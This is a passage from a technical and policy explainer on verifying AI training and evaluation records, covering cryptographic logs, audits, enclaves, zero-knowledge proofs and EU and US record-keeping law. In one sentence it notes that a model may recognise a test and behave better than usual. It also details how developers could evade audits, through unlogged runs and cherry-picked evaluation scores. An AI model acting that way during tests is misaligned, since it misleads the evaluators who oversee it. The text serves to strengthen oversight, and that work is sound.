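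The method produced identical weights on three types of GPU, for an image model with 23 million parameters and a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step, so a dishonest developer could do little to steer the result through its rounding choices.

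The main burden is the size of the log. For GPT-2, the log took up at least 18 megabytes per training step, and each step covered only 512 tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. At that rate, training even a model that small on ten trillion tokens would produce about 350 petabytes of rounding decisions.

There are two ways to do without the log. Arun and colleagues wrote GPU software that always adds numbers in the same order, but it made a one-billion-parameter model about 60% slower. The other way is to fix the software settings, which may be enough if the auditor uses the same type of GPU as the developer. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports that this slowed a seven-billion-parameter model by 1.6% to 8.2% on eight GPUs. But for one common way of dividing very large models among GPUs, the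 settings that give repeatable results cut communication speed by 64% to 89%.

### What 300 random checks can find

An auditor who can't afford to repeat a whole run can repeat random pieces of it. If a fraction p of the log entries are false and the auditor checks n of them at random, then:

```
chance of finding at least one  =  1 - (1 - p)^n

1 - 0.99^300  =  1 - 0.049  =  0.951
```

If 1% of the entries in a log are false, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. That chance is almost the same for a log of a million entries as for a log of a billion. If only 0.1% of entries are false, the chance falls to 26%, according to a table in Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026). Getting back to 95% takes 3,000 checks.

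The developer must commit to every entry before the auditor draws the sample. Otherwise, it could repair the chosen entries before the auditor checks them. The 95% figure also holds only if every check of a false entry detects it. If only half do, the figure drops to 78%. A failed check doesn't prove cheating, because a hardware fault can produce the same mismatch. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to agree beforehand on how to investigate failed checks.

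Random checks work well for detecting widespread cheating but are likely to miss a single bad entry. If bio-0007 affected only one of 10,000 stretches of training, 300 random checks would have a 3% chance of including that stretch.

R18 escapes altogether. It has no entries in the log, so the auditor can't draw one, and all 300 checks pass.

### Letting the hardware vouch for a run

Evidence can come from a chip rather than from the developer. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes a prototype in which a TPM, the kind of security chip discussed earlier, records digests of a computer's firmware and system software as the computer starts. The TPM then does the same for the training code, the data and the finished weights, and issues a certificate that ties them together. An auditor can use this certificate to check that the declared code and data produced these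 weights, without repeating the training.

The prototype works only for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. When Aguirre and Millet announced it, no third party had audited it. They gave no figure for its overhead.

As with any tamper-resistant hardware, the auditor has to trust the manufacturer and trust that the keys have stayed secret. Srivastava and colleagues warn that with attested GPUs, one extracted key destroys the guarantee. The developer has the chips in its own building and, if Garrett's estimate is right, could easily afford to extract a key from a TPM.

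*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that AI chips could occasionally save and sign a digest of the part of the model each holds in memory. The developer would then have to show that every digest matches a run in its training log. This could expose R18 if it ran on such chips, because its weights would not match any logged run. The 2025 report rates this method as moderately feasible and expects it to take one to five years. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that chips designed from the start for verification would take six to ten years.

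### Recording the network traffic

Cankaya, whose proposal for optical taps came up in connection with nuclear sensors, wants to avoid relying on any chip that both sides must trust. The design is for rival governments, but an auditor and a developer could use it in the same way:

1. The auditor installs taps on the cables that leave a group of servers. The taps hash all the traffic and send only the digests to the auditor.
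2. The developer stores the traffic itself.
3. Later, the auditor picks some of the digests at random.
4. The developer feeds the matching traffic into a sealed set of computers in its own data centre. Each side supplies some of these computers, and they repeat the work independently.
5. If their results agree, a short verdict leaves the building.

The auditor already has the digests when it draws the sample, so the developer can't tailor the data to the sample. A developer that can't produce data matching the digests fails the check. The taps record everything that crosses the cables, whether or not the developer logs it, so R18 would leave digests that the developer has to explain.

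Each side trusts only its own computers, and both can inspect the simple optical parts that copy the light. But the system needs guards, sensors and inspections to make sure no data leaves by another route.

Training is harder to monitor in this way than answering users' requests, because GPUs exchange far more data with one another during training. The taps would have to surround the entire training cluster or sample its internal traffic. Cankaya's target is for the system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The design is a working draft, and some of its components don't exist yet.

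### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

All these methods require someone or something outside the developer's control to process the developer's data. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this, because it lets the auditor verify a statement about hidden data without learning anything else about the data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes such proofs for a limited kind of fine-tuning. The auditor learns the digests of the starting and finished models and can check that the developer followed the declared procedure and used only permitted data, without seeing the training examples.

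The problem is that a proof takes far more computation than the original calculation. Arun and colleagues estimate at least 10,000 times as much. They cite a system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small neural network. At that speed, proving R17's 180,000 steps would take about five years, even if R17 were as small as that network.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving only random samples:

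1. Before training, the developer publishes digests of the data, the initial weights and a confidential description of the training procedure.
2. During training, the GPUs hash six intermediate results per layer at every step, and the auditor's taps hash the traffic between machines.
3. The auditor picks a step and some random entries from its results.
4. The developer reruns that step and proves that the chosen entries follow from the declared procedure and match the digests.

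As before, if at least 1% of the entries are wrong, a random sample of 4,605 has a probability of at most about 10^-20 of missing them all. The proofs can also include a running total of the computation used, so a developer who exceeds a declared limit will fail the check.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that without the taps, a developer could make up a consistent set of digests for training that never happened.

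They estimate that all this would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters, and that a usable proof of concept is about 36 months away. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, or models that use only some of their parameters for each token, as many of the largest now do. It also has 13 unsolved problems. They consider the riskiest to be proving backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust the weights, and write that nobody has done this for a model with a million parameters or more. They overlook the system that took 15 minutes a step, which Srivastava and colleagues say handled ten million parameters. Even so, a frontier model is tens of thousands of times larger than that.

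*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has the developer prove how well a finished model predicts test texts, rather than how it was trained. The developer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the texts. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second. This is far closer to practical use, but the proof covers only the model's behavior on those texts. If the model predicts a confidential document suspiciously well, the developer probably trained on it, but a poor prediction doesn't rule that out.

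| Method | What the auditor must rely on | Extra cost to the developer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rerun with a rounding log | its own rerun, with access to the data and weights | 20% to 40% more training time | tested on models with up to 117 million parameters |
| TPM attestation | the chip's manufacturer, and keys that nobody has extracted | no published figure | prototype for fine-tuning |
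| Network taps | its own devices and a guarded perimeter | target below 10% of hardware cost | working draft |
| Sampled zero-knowledge proofs | the proof system and the network taps | estimated 2% to 10% of training cost | proof of concept about 36 months away |

### Looking for a run that nobody logged

The auditor has to know which machines to watch, whichever method it chooses. R18 could have run in a building without taps, on chips that don't produce signatures.

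Financial auditors look for missing entries by tracing outside evidence, such as third-party confirmations, into a company's books. An AI auditor can do the same with computing time. Suppose chip sellers' delivery records show that the developer has 1,000 training chips, which could supply 720,000 chip-hours over 30 days. If R17's log accounts for 412,600 of these, the developer has to explain the other 307,400.

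The developer may say that the chips were answering users' questions, which the auditor can check against customers' bills, or that they were idle, which the auditor can check against the electricity supplier's meter readings. For chips that are supposed to stay idle from now on, Cankaya suggests filling their memory with random data and demanding random pieces of it back within a tight deadline, so that there is no room for a hidden model. But if the developer rented the chips for R18 under another company's name, they won't appear in the developer's delivery records, and the auditor will have to ask cloud providers who their customers are.

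## Evaluation records: omitted runs, secret test items and who should sign

An auditor who compares chip deliveries with logged chip-hours might notice an unlogged training run. An unlogged evaluation is much easier to hide, because running R17 on 100 test items might occupy a few chips for several minutes, which nobody could distinguish from a data centre's ordinary work.

Tests take so little compute that an auditor can repeat one to check a score, but a developer can also repeat one until it gets a score it likes. Evaluations differ from training in two other ways. The test items may have to stay secret, since a developer that knows them can train on them. And the model tested may not be the one the public gets.

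### The best of 20 runs

Suppose a test has 100 items that ask for dangerous help, and R17 refuses each of them half the time. A single run will rarely score exactly 50%. Scores typically vary by about 5 points, and the best of 20 runs averages about 59%:

```
spread of one run   =  √(0.5 · 0.5 / 100)  =  0.05, or 5 points
average best of 20  =  50 + 1.87 · 5       =  59.3
```

On average, the highest of 20 random draws lies 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If the pass mark is 55%, a developer has an 18% chance of passing if it runs the test once and a 98% chance if it runs the test 20 times and keeps the best result.

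The developer signs the log of its best run and deletes the other 19. Every transcript in that log is genuine and the signature is valid, but a reader will believe that R17 refuses 59% of dangerous requests.

Luck raises the best score less if the model responds consistently to each item. If R17 refuses half the items nine times out of ten and the other half one time in ten, the spread falls to 3 points and the best of 20 runs averages about 56%. A longer test also reduces the effect of luck, and with 10,000 items the best of 20 runs would average less than 51%.

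But a developer can also try different checkpoints or instructions to the model, rather than relying on luck alone. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that one leading developer tested 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and published only the top scorer.

### Fixing the plan before the first run

An auditor can expose omitted runs by making the developer commit to a plan:

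1. Before testing, the developer lodges a salted commitment with the auditor. It covers the digests of the test set, the scoring code and the model's weights, as well as the sampling settings, the number of runs and the rule for combining their scores.
2. Each run gets a number, such as 7 of 20, and its result includes that number and the plan's digest.
3. Whoever runs the test signs each result as soon as the run ends. The result lists the score for every item and the Merkle root of the transcripts.
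4. The auditor counts the results and treats a missing run as a failure.
5. The auditor picks some transcripts, the developer reveals them with inclusion proofs, and the auditor scores them again with the committed code.

If the plan requires reporting the average of 20 runs, the score will be close to 50%, with a spread of only about 1.1 points.

The last step catches false scores. Suppose the developer recorded ten failures as passes and reported 60 passes out of 100. Rescoring 20 transcripts chosen at random would have about a 90% chance of catching at least one false pass. Choosing all 20 from the claimed passes raises that to about 99%.

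A developer could watch the scores come in and stop a run that starts badly, so a cancelled run has to keep its number. The developer could also lodge 20 plans and later open only the one that makes the model look best. The auditor needs a complete list of the plans lodged for each model, so that unopened ones count as failures.

The procedure can't detect private rehearsals before the commitment. If the developer only got lucky in rehearsal, the committed run will still average 50%, unless the developer can repeat the lucky run exactly by reusing its random seed. To prevent this, the seed should come from a public randomness beacon after the commitment. But if the developer used its rehearsals to choose the best of 20 checkpoints, or trained the model on the test items, much of that advantage will carry over to the committed run. The best defence is to use items that the developer has never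 seen.

### Keeping the items secret

An evaluator can keep its test items secret until the test, but running the test usually reveals them to the developer. To question a proprietary model over the developer's API, the evaluator has to send the items in readable form. The developer can promise not to store them, but items also leak by accident. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence that test items had leaked into the training of about half of the 31 models it examined.

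The evaluator could avoid this by running the model on its own machines, but developers guard their weights closely. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's weights to protect a test.

The developer also needs protection, because an evaluator could swap in harder items after seeing the model's answers. The evaluator should therefore salt each item and file the Merkle root of the set before the test. In the plan, the evaluator commits to the items and the developer commits to the weights. If the developer disputes the score, the evaluator can reveal a few items, prove that they belonged to the set, and retire them, while keeping the rest secret.

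### Tying the score to the weights

In the invented log entry, the model's name is "R17-180000", but the developer can give that name to any file. A digest of the weights is much harder to misuse. If the developer releases the weights, anyone can hash them and compare the digests. If it only sells access over an API, customers see only the model's answers and, as Balan and colleagues point out, can't tell whether they are getting a cheaper version.

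Developers often convert the weights to lower precision to save money. This changes the digest, so the plan should contain the digest of the version that customers will use. Filters and standing instructions also affect how often a model refuses, so they need their own digests.

### What Inspect records

Inspect is a widely used free evaluation tool from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). It logs the test items, answers, scores and code version, and whether the code had uncommitted changes. It also writes a log when a run fails or is interrupted, which helps with numbering runs.

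Inspect doesn't sign or hash its logs. It identifies the model by name, and UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the reference for the log format, lists no field for a signature or for a digest of the weights or the test set. UK AISI's *Log Files* explains how to change a score after a run. The software keeps the old score and records who changed it and why, but the person making the change types in the name and the reason. Someone can also edit the file directly without leaving a trace. According to UK AISI's *Changelog*, none of the releases in October 2026 added signing or hashing.

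A developer can easily hash and sign each log with separate software, and can use an add-on to commit to a plan. *PRML* describes how the add-on hashes nine fields before the run, has an independent authority timestamp the hash, and can enter it in the transparency log Rekor. *PRML pre-registration integration for Inspect AI eval logs* explains how to check the finished log against that hash.

PRML is one person's project, and *Independent cryptographic review of PRML* is a request for funding to have experts review it. Among other things, they would check whether two programs could encode the same plan differently.

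### Who should sign

In some regulated fields, nobody signs test results in a way that a computer can check. In *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, Morrison describes how companies sent US health regulators test reports as PDFs, often containing screenshots. Morrison was one of those regulators and now works for EQTY Lab, which sells certificates backed by secure hardware.

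A signature's meaning depends on the signer. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) treats every signed claim as ending with the words "as attested by identity A", and readers can decide whose claims to accept.

| Signer | What a valid signature means | What the reader still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | the developer stands behind this result | that the developer ran the test as described and left nothing out |
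| Outside evaluator | the evaluator received these answers and gave them these scores | the evaluator, and that the developer connected it to the right model |
| Attested hardware | a genuine chip ran this code on these weights and items and got this score | the chip's maker, whoever has physical access to the chip, and that nobody discarded other results |

An evaluator that works over an API can't tell which model is answering. The developer could recognize the evaluator's account and connect it to a better-behaved model, and the evaluator would sign a misleading score without knowing it.

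It is best for the developer to sign the digest of the weights it will release, the evaluator to sign the commitment to the items and each numbered result, and the hardware to confirm that those weights and items produced that result.

### Attestable audits

The hardware for this is an enclave, also called a trusted execution environment. It is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Like a TPM, it can also sign a digest of the software it is running. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used one to test a secret model on secret items:

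1. The enclave starts from public software, creates an encryption key, and signs a statement that includes the key and the software's digest.
2. The developer and the auditor check the statement. The developer then uploads the encrypted weights, and the auditor uploads the encrypted items and scoring code.
3. The enclave runs the test and releases only the overall score.
4. It signs the digests of the model, the items and the code together with the score, and publishes the statement in a transparency log.

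Customers can then use the model inside an enclave that checks the model's digest and signs each answer, so they know which score applies to the model they are using.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 500 prompts from each of three tests. Amazon's enclaves had no GPUs, so the prototype produced 1.84 tokens a second, while a GPU without an enclave produced 202. The paper reports that the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but its price table shows that this figure is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens and the GPU $0.12, a ratio of about 48. Schnabl and colleagues expected enclaves with GPUs to reduce the ratio to about five.

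They also had to compress the model to fit it into memory, and they suggest that auditing the compressed version can stand in for auditing the full one. Their results give reason for caution, because the compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test and the uncompressed one scored 58.9%, though the two also ran with different context sizes.

GPU makers have since removed much of the overhead. Trask and colleagues cite less than 5% for enclaves on NVIDIA's H100 chip, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes newer systems that also encrypt the links between GPUs, which large models need.

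In November 2026 Trask and colleagues reported what they believe is the first test of one organization's proprietary model on another's secret test items. They ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an H100 enclave on prompts from AILuminate, a safety test by the industry group MLCommons. No model had processed these prompts before. A 2024 pilot had used only GPT-2 and five rows of data.

This is real progress, but Google built the model, owned the cloud, and ran the services that signed and verified the attestation. Part of Google's code was also closed to inspection. The evaluator, a nonprofit called AVERI, knew this and accepted the arrangement, but a regulator that suspected Google of cheating should not accept it.

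*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that enclaves depend on the cloud provider to protect them from physical attack, which is little help if the developer owns the data centre. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that enclaves still need research and development before governments can rely on them to check AI.

Enclaves don't prevent someone from reporting only the best of 20 runs either. Whoever hosts an enclave can switch it off or block an unwelcome result, so each run still needs a number. An enclave also can't detect whether the model recognized the test and behaved better than usual.

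### Zero-knowledge proofs of a score

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a score came from particular weights while keeping those weights secret, and it needs no special hardware. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) attached a proof to each of a model's outputs. Each proof contains a digest of the weights and shows that a model with those weights produced the output. Anyone can check that all the proofs contain the same digest and then recalculate the score. A customer who later doubts an answer can challenge the developer to prove that the same weights produced it.

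Generating proofs was far too slow for large models. One proof for a language model with 250,000 parameters took 2,781 seconds to generate and needed a 219-gigabyte key, although checking the proof took less than three seconds. Every token needs its own proof, so generating proofs for 100 answers of 100 tokens each would have taken about 322 days if done one after another.

By November 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) listed systems that needed between 0.02 and 0.9 seconds per token. The fastest figure comes from a vendor, which reports 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model. At that speed, the same 10,000 tokens would take about three minutes. Liang and colleagues also point out that the developer has to commit to a released model's weights only once for all later audits.

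*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster method, in which the developer commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation and reveals a random sample of them. For a model with seven billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas a full proof took 388 seconds. But the method checks only a sample, and each check reveals some of the weights.

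A proof can also cover less than its reader assumes. Most systems produce proofs about a version of the model with rounded numbers, which may answer differently from the one customers use. Xia and colleagues tested the public code for one prover and found that changing only the weights still produced a proof that passed. An auditor should run the same test before relying on any such software.

They also warn that a developer can choose weights that make a seemingly large model equivalent to a much smaller one, and its proofs will still be valid. That would cheat a customer who paid for the large model. It matters less to a safety regulator, as long as the developer gives the public the same weights that were tested.

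## Which guarantee each regulatory duty needs, and what to publish

A developer that expects trouble from an audit won't sign its logs or deposit digests unless someone requires it to. Europe, California and New York now have laws that require some AI developers to keep records, publish them or hand them over. None of these laws requires a hash, a MAC, a digital signature or an independent timestamp for training and test records, so a regulator that wants one has to ask for it.

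### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act places its strictest record-keeping duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Lawmakers postponed these duties in July because the supporting standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the amending law on EUR-Lex, the duties start on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

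Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the changes marked, contains the main duties:

- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation available to authorities for ten years after release.
- Article 19 requires the provider to keep the automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them.
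- Article 21 gives an authority access to the documentation and the logs if it makes a reasoned request.

Articles 12 and 19 cover logs from the system in use, not training logs. The technical documentation does cover development, and the European Commission's *Annex IV* requires it to include "test logs and all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". An ink signature would apparently meet this requirement, and the person signing normally works for the provider. Article 47 of the Act mentions electronic signatures as one option for the declaration of conformity, a short statement that the system meets the Act's requirements.

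A provider may be free to delete a log after six months, while an authority can ask about the same system for ten years. A digest would still exist after the log was deleted, but the log couldn't be recovered from it. An authority that wants digests should therefore also require the provider to keep the underlying files for as long as anyone might need to check them.

Article 18 also requires member states to plan for providers that go bankrupt within the ten years. This favors signatures over shared-key tags, because an authority with the public key can still check a bankrupt company's signatures, while the only other copy of a shared key may disappear with the company's servers.

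Article 9 requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". To enforce this, a regulator has to know when the provider chose the threshold, and the date typed in the file is not evidence of that. A commitment to the threshold, timestamped by an independent authority before the test, would show that the provider had already chosen it.

The Act also forbids importers to sell a system if they have reason to believe that its documentation is falsified, but gives them no method for detecting falsification. Zhao and colleagues similarly complain that Article 12 requires logs without specifying which records would settle a given claim or who should write them. Standards may fill some of these gaps. When Zhao and colleagues checked in September, an international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and a European one was awaiting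 approval, but they had not been able to read either.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

A large model such as R17 falls under different rules, whether or not anyone builds it into a high-risk system. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the developer of a general-purpose model must document how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found. It must give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for such models, and publish a summary of the training content. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It may also adopt rules for measuring computing resources and energy use so that the documentation is "comparable and verifiable", but a common way of calculating chip-hours doesn't show whether a developer changed the figure afterwards.

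Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Signatories of the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) promise to keep old versions of their documentation for ten years and to protect it from "unintended alterations". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes this as protection from unauthorized modification. Neither phrase covers a developer that deliberately alters its own records, so the Code, like most advice on protecting records, assumes that the record-keeper is honest.

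Another chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies to the most capable models. Developers must keep descriptions of their evaluations and safety measures for ten years and information about serious incidents for at least five. They must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments, but may wait to compile this material until the AI Office asks for it. A developer could therefore write its first orderly account of a March decision in October, with hindsight, and still follow the Code.

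Dates matter most for incident reports. The Code allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, so the AI Office needs that date to prove that a report was late. If the developer had to lodge a daily root that covered its internal incident tickets, a ticket's place in the tree would prove that the developer knew by that day, but would not rule out that someone there knew earlier.

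### California and New York

California (2025) enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. Section 22757.12, which Counsel Stack (2025) reproduces, requires large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The law also requires transparency reports and reports of critical safety incidents, and extends protection for whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The whistleblower rules may do more for completeness than cryptography could, because an employee can report a test they saw even if nobody logged it.

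SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets and security, but they must keep the unredacted text for five years. A salted commitment suits this duty well. If a developer publishes one beside each redacted document, the attorney general can later check whether the unredacted version it receives matches the one that existed at publication. The law also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and enforcing that ban would require proof that the developer made the statement.

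New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments this year replaced most of the text the legislature passed in 2025 with provisions modelled on California's law. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. The 2025 version would also have required test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Neither state requires developers to hash, sign or timestamp their records.

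### Cash registers and dishonest record-keepers

Tax authorities have dealt with dishonest record-keepers for much longer. A restaurant owner who wants to hide income can delete sales from the cash register, and some registers used to come with software for doing so. Germany and Austria responded by specifying the cryptography that registers must use.

Since 2020, German law has required electronic registers to use a certified security module. For each sale, the module, not the register's software, sets the time, assigns a transaction number and computes a signature. The regulation, KassenSichV, requires numbering that makes gaps visible. The owner must give every customer a receipt, and tax inspectors can arrive unannounced.

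Austria's rules date from 2017. The owner registers a smart card or similar device with the tax office, and a key in that device signs every receipt. Each receipt contains a value computed from the previous one, so the receipts form a hash chain. Each receipt also contains an encrypted running total of sales that the tax office can decrypt. An inspector can scan the code on a customer's receipt with a phone. If the signing device fails, the receipts must mention it, and the owner must report any failure that lasts more than 48 hours.

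These rules still don't catch a cash sale that the owner never enters. To find such sales, inspectors rely on customers who expect a receipt, test purchases, and comparisons of the recorded sales with the supplies the restaurant bought. An AI auditor makes a similar comparison when checking a log against chip deliveries.

AI laws could adopt two features of these systems: the key sits in a device that the suspect can't read, and outsiders keep copies of the record. The publication scheme below has only the second feature, because nobody yet sells a certified logging module for training clusters. A frontier model's training log therefore lacks the protected key that secures a German bakery's sales records.

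### What a qualified seal or timestamp does in court

EU law also attaches legal presumptions to some signatures and timestamps. Under the 2014 eIDAS regulation, a company uses an electronic seal where a person would use a signature. A seal is "qualified" if the company makes it with a certified device and has a certificate from a provider that a national authority supervises.

Under Article 35 of eIDAS, a court presumes that data with a qualified seal are intact and come from the company named in the certificate. Under Article 41, it presumes that a qualified timestamp's date and time are accurate and that the data have not changed since. A 2024 amendment added a presumption that the entries in a qualified electronic ledger are intact and in the right order.

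The other side can rebut a presumption only by producing evidence. The presumption helps most with the weakest premises of the non-repudiation argument, that the key was the developer's and that nobody had stolen it. A developer that blames a thief for a damaging March log would have to offer some evidence of the theft. With an ordinary signature, the regulator might have to show that there was no theft. A court can't reject an ordinary signature just because it is electronic or unqualified, but it doesn't have to presume anything about it.

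The presumption attached to a qualified seal doesn't cover whether the content is true, so a seal on an invented log proves only that the log came from the developer. The presumption also depends on the seal's algorithm. If the provider still uses elliptic curves, a developer could cite the December announcements as evidence against its own seal. A regulator should therefore ask for post-quantum signatures alongside the qualified seal and keep the timestamps renewed.

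American federal courts have a more modest rule. Since 2017, Rule 902(14) of the Federal Rules of Evidence has let a qualified person certify that copied data matches the original, usually by comparing hash values, so no witness has to appear just to authenticate the copy. The certification doesn't establish who wrote the original.

### The weakest mechanism for each task

A regulator doesn't need the strongest mechanism for every duty:

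| What the regulator has to do | Weakest mechanism that is enough | A duty where this matters |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that someone changed a record after filing | a digest that the regulator has held since the filing | ten-year retention of documentation |
| Satisfy itself about who sent a record | an HMAC tag | incident reports |
| Prove in court who made a statement | a digital signature under a registered key | SB 53's ban on false statements |
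| Prove in court when a record existed | an independent timestamp | test thresholds fixed in advance |
| Catch two versions of a record | recipients who compare digests, or one named transparency log if there are many recipients | documentation that several authorities receive |
| Notice that someone removed an entry from a filed log | a digest or root filed together with the number of entries | automatic logs |
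| Detect an event that nobody recorded | no mark is enough, only a record that someone else writes | complete incident reporting |

The second row stops short of court because the regulator could have made the tag itself.

### When a plain digest is enough

Whether a digest needs a signature depends on who will rely on the record. Suppose the developer filed a digest of its March log with the regulator, and after an accident in October it produces the log to show that it tested the model properly. The regulator knows that it didn't invent its own copy of the digest, so a match is enough. The only risk to the developer is that the regulator might lose the digest or deny having received it, and a signed receipt protects against both.

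Now suppose the log is damaging, and the regulator got it from a former employee. The log matches the lodged digest, but the developer tells the court that it never sent that digest and that the regulator must have computed it from a forged log. To use a record against the developer, the regulator therefore needs the developer's signature on the digest. A plain digest is enough when the developer is the one relying on the record.

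An officer can instead sign by hand, on a letter that contains the 64 characters of the digest. This gives a court something familiar to examine, costs nothing and doesn't depend on lattices or elliptic curves. It would also be a sensible way to satisfy Annex IV, since a million-line test log is too long to sign by hand. A letter is probably the best choice for one report a year, but software is more practical for a training run that needs a signature every day.

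### A publication scheme for a 90-day run

Take an invented run, R19, that lasts 90 days and produces about 50,000 log entries a day. Before it starts, an officer of the developer registers two public keys with the regulator in person, one for ML-DSA-65 and one for SLH-DSA-128s. The two sides also agree on the encoding rule, the timestamp authority, the transparency log and a daily deadline. After that, the developer does the following every day:

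1. It numbers each entry x and computes a leaf from it with a fresh 256-bit salt r.
2. At midnight it builds a Merkle tree from the day's leaves.
3. It writes a short statement that contains the root, and signs it with both keys.
4. It has the timestamp authority stamp the signatures.
5. It submits the signed statement to the transparency log and sends the regulator a copy, together with the log's receipt.

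```
leaf  =  H( 0 ‖ r ‖ E(x) )

{"run":"R19","day":37,"entries":50000,"root":"8c1f...",
 "previous":"e07a...","keys":["51d2...","9b40..."]}
```

The field "previous" contains the digest of the statement for day 36. A day without training still needs a statement, since otherwise the developer could claim that no training took place on a day whose statement is missing. On day 90 the developer adds a closing statement with the total number of entries and a digest of the finished weights.

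The scheme produces very little data. With ML-DSA-65 alone, the roots and signatures come to about 300 kilobytes:

```
one day   =  32 + 3,309   =    3,341 bytes
90 days   =  90 · 3,341   =  300,690 bytes
```

The SLH-DSA-128s signatures bring the total to about one megabyte. Separate ML-DSA-65 signatures for all 4.5 million entries would take about 15 gigabytes. To prove that one entry belongs to a day's root, the developer sends the entry, its salt and at most 16 digests (512 bytes).

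The developer can still rewrite a day's log until midnight. If item 217 scores 0 at noon, the developer has twelve hours to change the entry. A regulator that finds this too long can require a root every hour. Over 90 days, the 2,160 roots and their ML-DSA-65 signatures take about 7.2 megabytes. For evaluations, an even better option is for an outside evaluator to sign each result as soon as the run ends.

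### Trade secrets and metadata

Most of what the developer records stays private:

| Item | Who sees it |
|---|---|
| Public keys, encoding rule, names of the timestamp authority and the log | everyone |
| Daily statements, signatures, timestamps and log receipts | everyone |
| Entries that the auditor picks, with their salts and inclusion proofs | the auditor and, if necessary, the regulator |
| Weights and training data | the auditor, under controlled access, for reruns |
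| Other entries, their salts and the private signing keys | only the developer |

Trade secrets are no reason for a developer to refuse to lodge a root, because the salts keep the root from revealing anything about the day's content. Authorities must also treat what they receive under Article 53 as confidential. A developer can still reasonably argue about which entries it should open, and to whom.

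The statements do leak metadata. A rival could see when R19 started, how long it lasted and on which days it produced few entries, perhaps because of a crash. The developer can hide this by publishing one daily statement that covers all the company's runs and tests, and by padding every day's tree to the same number of leaves. Because of the salts, outsiders can't tell a blank leaf from a real one.

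The padding gives the developer a new way to cheat. It could log item 217 twice, once with a score of 0 and once with a score of 1, then open whichever entry suits it and pass the other off as a blank. To catch this, the auditor should also pick leaves at random by position and have the developer open them, whatever they contain.

A record's length can also leak information. Kao points out that an unusually long medical record may reveal that it contains a scan or lengthy clinical notes. Kao proposes reducing every log entry to a fixed number of digests, typically no more than twelve. At 32 bytes each, twelve digests take up 384 bytes before the signature is added. In the R19 scheme, only digests routinely leave the company, so lengths would mainly reveal information to whoever stores the encrypted entries, such as a cloud provider.

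### Deleting personal data

Transcripts can contain personal data, and the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, lets people demand its erasure. Nobody may alter the log, but the developer can delete a transcript's text and keep its digest, because the Merkle tree needs only the digest as its leaf.

Kodathala's gateway, which works this way, also logs each round of deletions. But it doesn't salt the digests, so anyone who suspects that a deleted message was "I am pregnant" can hash that phrase and compare the digests. Data-protection authorities generally treat a digest as personal data as long as anyone can link it to a person in this way.

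The salt solves the problem if the developer deletes it together with the text. Copies of both may survive on backup tapes, so the safest method is to encrypt each entry and its salt under a separate key, then destroy that key to delete the entry. For R19, the keys would take about 144 megabytes. The developer should not derive them all from one master key to save space, because anyone with the master key could recompute a destroyed key. An auditor who received the transcript must also delete that copy.

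This may not count as erasure. France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, considered commitments on blockchains in 2018 and found that destroying the secret part comes close to erasure, but left open whether it is legally equivalent. The GDPR also makes exceptions for data that a company needs to meet a legal obligation or deal with legal claims, so a developer may have to keep some records that a person wants deleted.

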